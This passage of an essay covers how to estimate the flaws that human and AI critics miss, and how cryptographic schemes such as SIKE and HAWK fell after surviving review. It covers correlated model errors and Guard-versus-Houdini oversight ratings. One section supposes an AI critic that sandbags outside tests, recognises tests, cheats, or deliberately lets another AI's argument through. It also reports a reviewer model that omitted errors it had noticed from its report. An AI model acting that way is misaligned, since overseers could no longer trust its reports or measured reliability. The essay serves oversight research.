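Many serious flaws also leave nothing in the text for a critic to notice. Alharbi made sure that each altered paper still contained evidence against the planted error, because otherwise reviewers couldn't fairly be expected to find it. But a study with no control group, or an argument that ignores a decisive consideration, can be internally consistent. Zubeldia and colleagues' test doesn't cover missing controls either.

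If an arguer has had a chance to learn what a critic misses, the critic's detection rate has to be measured on flawed arguments that the arguer produced afterwards, as described earlier. Planted and natural errors are unlike flaws that the arguer chose because the critic tends to miss them.

### Overlap between critics

If two critics examine the same argument separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who independently used it for waterfowl in 1930.

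Suppose one critic finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are the same. The first critic found six of the second critic's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 12 flaws are 60% of the total, there are 20. Between them the critics have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain. In general, if the critics find n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> flaws and share m, the estimated total is:

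N = n<sub>1</sub>n<sub>2</sub> / m

With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. Webster and Kemp show that widely used estimates of this kind are often too low. If every total from 16 upwards was equally likely beforehand, the expected number of unfound flaws in the example is almost nine, and the chance that more than four remain is about two in three.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. In the first study, nobody knew the true number of defects in the designs, so the engineers couldn't immediately check their estimates. Later researchers planted 15 to 29 defects in each of four documents to compare versions of the method.

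The formula assumes that the second critic is no more likely to find a flaw the first critic found than any other flaw. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the example actually contains 40 flaws, 20 of which neither critic can recognize. The critics would still find 12 and 10 flaws with the same overlap, so the formula would still estimate a total of 20. That would imply four unfound flaws when there were actually 24.

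Zubeldia and colleagues' results let us check the formula against a known total. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 of the 177 errors and Claude Code with detailed instructions found 108. The published correlation between their findings implies that they shared about 87, so together they found about 146. The formula estimates a total of about 155, which would leave about nine errors unfound, but about 31 remained. The formula gave this underestimate even though these two reviewers overlapped less than most pairs in the study.

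The estimate can also be too high. If one critic checks only citations and the other checks only calculations, they will share few findings however thorough they are. False flags also raise the estimate, because two critics rarely invent the same flaw. If four of the first critic's 12 findings in the example are false, the correct estimate is 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13, instead of 20.

Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect in a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared an ordinary text search for places where one part of the proof used another with an almost complete record of those uses. About 18% of the search's matches were false, and capture-recapture gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number.

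### Language models with the same blind spots

Language models often make the same mistakes, so shared blind spots are a serious problem when AI systems act as critics. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead anyone to expect. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They therefore match on 82%. The simplest version of the measure is:

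κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident the models are.

In a comparison of 130 models on multiple-choice questions, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after accounting for accuracy. A critic may therefore miss an arguer's mistakes if the two are similar models.

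Kim and colleagues also found, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

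Adding more models doesn't help much if their errors are strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes the panel was worth is:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

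When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority verdict was no more accurate than the best single judge. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers, but this can't easily explain why the models departed from the human majority on the same items.

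Models also share errors when they estimate quantities. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction. Averaging the models' estimates would have reduced their persistent errors to just over a quarter of their size if those errors had been independent, but it hardly reduced them on most of the question sets.

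### Whether different critics are worth having

A more diverse pair of critics isn't necessarily a better one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the critics' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[m<sub>1</sub>(1 − m<sub>1</sub>)m<sub>2</sub>(1 − m<sub>2</sub>)]

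If two critics each miss 40% of flawed arguments and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 23% of flawed arguments get past both, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 reduces the 23% to 18%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but halving each critic's miss rate reduces it to 9%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims, partly by training classifiers to read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

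Two independent critics can catch more errors together than either does alone, but they can still miss many if both are weak. Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewers, Skepthical and Claude Code, had almost uncorrelated findings for numerical and citation errors in astrophysics. Both were good at finding numerical errors, so their rates imply that together they missed only about 2% of them. They were much worse at finding citation errors, and together missed about 40%.

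Testers can sometimes prove that two critics share an error without knowing which answers are right. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims in the same six pairs out of 100, they accept the same false claim in at least 6% of the pairs.

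The true error rate may be much higher. Two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent, so this check can't detect their mistake. A critic that has learned not to contradict itself may score almost perfectly and still have many blind spots.

### Finding more with more effort

An effort curve plots the number of flaws a critic has found against the time, computation or number of attempts it has used. If the curve is still rising steeply, an argument that has survived so far has survived an incomplete search. Xi and colleagues' results give two points on such a curve for each model, showing how often the planted error was among the model's first three guesses and how often it was among the first ten.

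| Model | Error in first 3 guesses | Error in first 10 guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

With seven more guesses, Gemini found only another 4% of the errors. GPT 5 found almost twice as many errors as Gemini with the same number of guesses, and still missed about 60%. Someone who had seen only Gemini's results might have wrongly concluded that few errors were left.

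A critic can stop finding new flaws because it has reached its limit, even though flaws remain. Suppose an argument has 20 flaws. On each attempt, a critic has a 40% chance of finding each of 15 flaws, but it can't find the other five. On average it will have found six flaws after one attempt, 13.8 after five and 14.9 after ten. These averages would be the same if the argument had only the 15 flaws the critic can find.

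A plateau may also be temporary. If the critic had a 1% chance per attempt of finding each of the five remaining flaws, it would find on average less than half a flaw between its tenth and twentieth attempts, so the curve would look almost flat to an observer who stopped at 20. After 300 attempts, the critic would probably have found nearly all of them.

A better test of a plateau is to use a critic that works differently, such as one that runs calculations instead of only reading. If the new critic immediately finds new flaws, the first had reached its own limit, whereas finding none is some evidence that few flaws remain, though the two critics may share blind spots.

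### Ratings from contests

Critics can also earn ratings from contests, as chess players do. Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), studied games between a Guard and a Houdini, a model that tries to get past it. They played every Guard against every Houdini and used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the standard Elo formula gives:

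P(Guard wins) = 1 / [1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>]

A Guard rated 100 points below its opponent should win 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points below should win 9%. Ratings can therefore predict how often a critic will beat an arguer it has never faced. Engels and colleagues also modeled how skill at a particular game depends on general ability, which could help predict how critics will do against arguers stronger than any available now.

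Ratings measure only relative strength, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. A high rating shows that a critic does better than other critics against the same opponents, but not that it catches most flaws. If every opponent is poor at hiding flaws, even the best-rated critic may be easy to fool.

A single rating also can't show where a particular critic is weak. A critic might beat every strong arguer except one that has learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as the arguer in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did. The formula would underestimate that arguer's chances against this critic. The safest use of ratings is to choose among critics, with a separate test of how often the chosen critic misses the relevant kind of flaw.

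### Critics that don't do their best

All of these methods measure what a critic did in a test, which may differ from what it can do. Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with short instructions and 61% with detailed ones, using the same model and tools. It could run programs in both cases, but it wrote no longer scripts to check papers when given the short instructions and 21 when given the detailed ones. Even with the detailed instructions, it never looked up a cited paper, although it had access to a large archive of them.

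A critic can also find a flaw and leave it out of its report. Fang and colleagues found that ProReviewer had recorded some of the planted errors in its working notes but hadn't mentioned them in the final review. A detection rate based only on the report therefore understates how many flaws the critic noticed, but it is the relevant rate for someone relying on the report.

The opposite problem, a critic that works harder in tests than in ordinary use, is more dangerous because its measured detection rate will be too high. A critic might do this deliberately, for instance to let another AI system's argument through in ordinary use. Cheating could also inflate the measured rate. Teo and colleagues point out that a system could find the original version of an altered paper online and compare the two.

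One precaution is to plant errors in the critic's ordinary work without telling it. Godlee and colleagues did this with one group of human reviewers, who didn't know they were in a study. These reviewers did no worse than the others, but that is weak evidence about AI critics, which may recognize a test from the way the planted errors are written. Even a critic that can't recognize tests may be more lenient with one arguer than with others, and testing it on other arguers' work won't reveal this.

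### Measured false alarms

To measure false alarms, testers also need documents without planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewers read an unaltered copy of each paper. Apart from the two small models, fewer than 9% of each reviewer's objections to the astrophysics papers were clearly false. For the machine learning papers, the rate was 11.5% to 22.7% for single models with detailed instructions and below 10% for the other large systems.

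These percentages are shares of objections, not the probability that the critic defeats a flawless argument. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions made 69 objections to the 15 unaltered machine learning papers, and nine were clearly false. If those nine were to nine different papers, 60% of the papers received a false objection. A judge who upheld every objection would then reject most of the papers at least partly for a bad reason.

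Most of the other objections were about real or arguable problems in unaltered papers. Skepthical made 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and only three were clearly false. So an unaltered paper can still have flaws, and a real flaw doesn't necessarily defeat the paper's argument. To measure a false-alarm rate, someone has to decide which problems would be serious enough to defeat the argument.

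More detailed instructions can raise both the share of errors a critic finds and the share of its objections that are false. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word list of the kinds of error to look for. With this list, Claude Opus 4.7 found 52.5% of the astrophysics errors, up from 36.7% with the short instructions, but the share of its objections that were clearly false rose from 1% to 19.3%. Most of the additional false objections were about mathematics. Across the larger systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to the astrophysics papers were false, compared with 67% for the machine learning papers.

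These figures are less certain than the detection rates. The AI judges agreed closely on whether a report had identified a planted error, but much less on whether an objection to an unaltered paper was false, and no human checked those decisions.

In Fang and colleagues' study, two people checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reports, both praise and criticism, and found that 84% had proper support in the paper under review. In many of the others, ProReviewer had misread a table or added an explanation that the paper didn't give. When Alharbi's models received only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described figures the models had never seen.

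Testers can get a more useful figure by asking the critic for a final verdict on both the original and the altered copy of each paper. A critic that rejects both may have named the planted error, but the error didn't change its verdict.

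## Claims that survived expert scrutiny and later fell

Cryptography has the clearest record of claims that people accepted because attempts to refute them failed. Designers publish an encryption or signature scheme and claim that breaking it would take an impractical amount of computation. Other cryptographers try to break it, and if they keep failing, people start to rely on it. As Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) put it, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

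Designers can often prove that breaking their cryptographic scheme would require solving a certain mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. A guess at a secret key is easy to check, so a general proof that keys are hard to find would also settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is easy to solve. Confidence that these problems are hard therefore comes mainly from failed attempts to solve them.

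### Two schemes that fell suddenly

SIKE is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It is based on a 2011 design that David Jao and Luca De Feo intended to resist quantum computers. For 11 years, the time needed for the best general attacks grew exponentially with key size. Researchers found faster attacks on unusual variants, but not on SIKE itself. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version.

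On 5 July 2022 the US standards body, NIST, moved SIKE into the fourth round of its contest for quantum-resistant schemes. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it before the end of the month, as they recount in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023). Their program solved Microsoft's challenge in less than five minutes. Breaking the sizes proposed for real use took from less than an hour to about 20 hours, according to Sutherland (2022) in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. Jao (2022) publicly accepted the result as "legitimate, and very impressive" in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*.

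SIKE's users have to exchange some extra information for the method to work, and cryptographers had believed this information was useless to an attacker. Castryck and Decru showed that an attacker could use it, by applying a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. So the main idea behind the rebuttal, unlike Stanford's unconceived alternatives, was in print before SIKE existed, but the people attacking SIKE hadn't realized that it applied. The underlying mathematical problem may still be hard without the extra information.

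The cryptographer Chris Peikert, quoted by StatNano (2022), said that serious attacks usually come soon after a scheme appears, build up gradually, or only weaken the scheme. SIKE instead went from "essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years" to a total break. Anyone judging by the progress of attacks up to June 2022 would have been reassured.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm who sent a message. It entered a newer NIST contest that began with 40 candidates, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026). It was one of the nine left in May 2026, when NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced the next round. But in the discussion thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quotes NIST as saying that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed to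 be better understood.

In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about a much better attack, which it published on 28 July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with one researcher who was not an expert in lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which HAWK is built. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would lead to an attack, but had not shown whether anyone could do so.

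The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a small test version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the original security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which larger keys would reduce. Its designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

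The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. The search could easily have failed, since the first of the two Claude agents that looked at the main idea rejected it as infeasible before the second made it work.

The reviewers also missed a false claim in HAWK's specification, which cited a published analysis as evidence that HAWK had some additional security properties. Dao (2026) refuted this claim in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. The claim failed partly because HAWK's reference software hardly checks whether a key is valid.

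### How often survivors fall

SIKE and HAWK are well known because they fell, so they don't show how often schemes fall. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) avoids this problem by following all 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its first contest for quantum-resistant cryptography. He counts a submission as broken if its smallest proposed version is known to be easier to break than AES-128, a widely used cipher. The table shows how many were broken by 1 November 2023.

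| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, not selected | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The first round exposed 21 of the 33 submissions now known to be breakable, or 64%. (Bernstein once gives the number as 20, but his list has 21 names.) Surviving the round was evidence of security, since 75% of the survivors were still unbroken in 2023, compared with 52% of all submissions. But 64% is an upper limit on the round's detection rate, which will drop to 54% if six more of the survivors turn out to be breakable.

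Surviving early attacks also predicted surviving later ones. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that by the end of 2017, within days of the 69 submissions' publication, cryptanalysts had attacked eight of them. They broke 30% of the submissions during the first round, which lasted a little over a year. Over the next almost five years, they broke the survivors at an average rate of about 6% a year. At a constant 6%, nearly half the survivors would fall within ten years, though the rate should drop as the weaker schemes disappear.

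The schemes that NIST selected did worse than the ones it passed over. NIST selected 28 of the 48 survivors, including ten of the 12 breakable ones, while a random selection would have included seven on average. Bernstein calculates that a result this bad would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but his calculation treats the breaks as independent, and he acknowledges that they weren't. The 12 breaks came from only about seven discoveries, one of which broke four similar schemes at once, so the difference could easily be luck.

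Bernstein suggests that if it isn't, NIST may have valued speed over security, or its selections may have attracted more attackers. In the second case, some schemes that NIST passed over may have survived only because few people tried to break them.

Bernstein's figures are probably too low, because he counts a scheme as unbroken whenever it is unclear how much computation the best attack needs, and his count stops in 2023. The figures also describe new designs in a contest, some of which were broken almost immediately, so they aren't a good estimate for older cryptography, let alone for arguments in other fields.

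### Schemes that have held

Some of the 69 have held up well. NIST standardised versions of Kyber and Dilithium in 2024 as ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Classic McEliece, SPHINCS+ and HQC were also unbroken in Bernstein's count. HQC reached the fourth round alongside SIKE, and NIST later chose it for standardisation, as NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* reports.

A scheme can hold in practice while long-term confidence in it falls. In late November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum attack, found by Claude, on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), 21 cryptographers found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. But the attack gets relatively better as the problems grow in a certain way. The research lowered Anthropic's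 confidence that lattices with this kind of structure will stay secure, and raised its confidence in lattices without it.

Security can also weaken gradually. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) describes a 2010 lattice scheme whose designers thought it would take 2<sup>150</sup> operations to break. Many later papers have each made attacks a little faster, and together they have brought the number of operations far below that estimate. Bernstein also criticises a defence of ML-KEM based on the claim that no known attack of one narrow kind beat the general methods. That claim excluded software flaws and improvements in the general methods themselves. A claim can survive indefinitely if its defenders narrow it after each successful attack.

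AES has a stronger record. It has been a US standard since 2001, and the best attacks Green discusses work only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten or more. Claude made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still requires an impossible amount of data.

Anthropic reports that Claude hardly tried at first and treated better attacks on AES as impossible, writing that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. Claude found the improvement only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep going. A scheme's reputation for surviving attacks can discourage people and AI systems from making serious new attempts, so the scheme survives longer.

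### Kempe's proof and proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians accept many proofs partly because careful readers have found no error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Other mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw.

Kempe sets aside one country, colours the rest of the map, and then puts the country back. If its neighbours already use all four colours, he frees one of them by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. A country with five neighbours can require two swaps. Each swap works alone, but Heawood drew a map on which doing both gives the same colour to two countries that share a border. A reader who tried the method on a few ordinary maps would probably have seen it work.

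Nobody knows how many readers checked Kempe's proof closely. In the experiments described earlier, medical reviewers missed about seven in ten planted errors, so the proof may have had few thorough checks in its 11 years in print. Mathematics also has no count like Bernstein's. People remember Kempe's proof because it failed, so it can't show how often accepted proofs turn out to be wrong.

The attack on SIKE showed that the claim of security was false, whereas Heawood refuted only Kempe's argument for the four colour theorem, which was true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to work through more cases than a person could check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which a computer checked every logical step.

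The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more extreme example. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found it with Claude. He released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. That is too many to search for a gap by eye, but Lean checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Kempe's readers accepted his proof because they had failed to find a gap, whereas a gap in a Lean proof makes the check fail.

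As with OpenAI's Lean proofs, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and Green warns that small differences in wording matter. Reading the formal statement of a famous conjecture takes far less work than searching the whole proof for errors, but new results are harder to check because they have no familiar statement to compare with. Anthropic's lattice papers came with 132 main statements that Lean had checked, and The Hacker News reports that the company left readers to judge how well these matched the papers.

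### Years and effort

A claim's age is a poor measure of how hard people have tried to refute it. HAWK's two years of review may have included very little work on the question that Claude answered. Green thinks too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, even older ones such as RSA, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Claude's 60 hours aren't directly comparable with the reviewers' two years, because several agents worked at once and built on published human research.

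A failed attack shows only what the critics of the time could do. Castryck and Decru used mathematics that others hadn't applied to SIKE, and Claude could test known ideas against HAWK more thoroughly than HAWK's human reviewers had. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said the weaknesses "have always existed" but didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how long the algorithms had withstood attack.

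A scheme gains fresh support when a new kind of critic fails to break it. For example, Claude searched for better non-quantum attacks on mainstream lattice schemes and found none. This is stronger evidence than another year without news of an attack, because the same company's models had recently broken other schemes.

Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, however, so this kind of evidence is scarce. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) is an exception. It reports that AI agents found eight published constructions that failed to do what their designers claimed, and found no attack on three other targets. The paper presents these as case studies, so the proportion that failed isn't an estimate of how much published cryptography is breakable.

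Some critics keep their successes secret too. IBM researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in 1974, but kept it secret until others published it around 1990. A scheme may therefore have survived many more attacks than anyone has reported, or someone may already have broken it.
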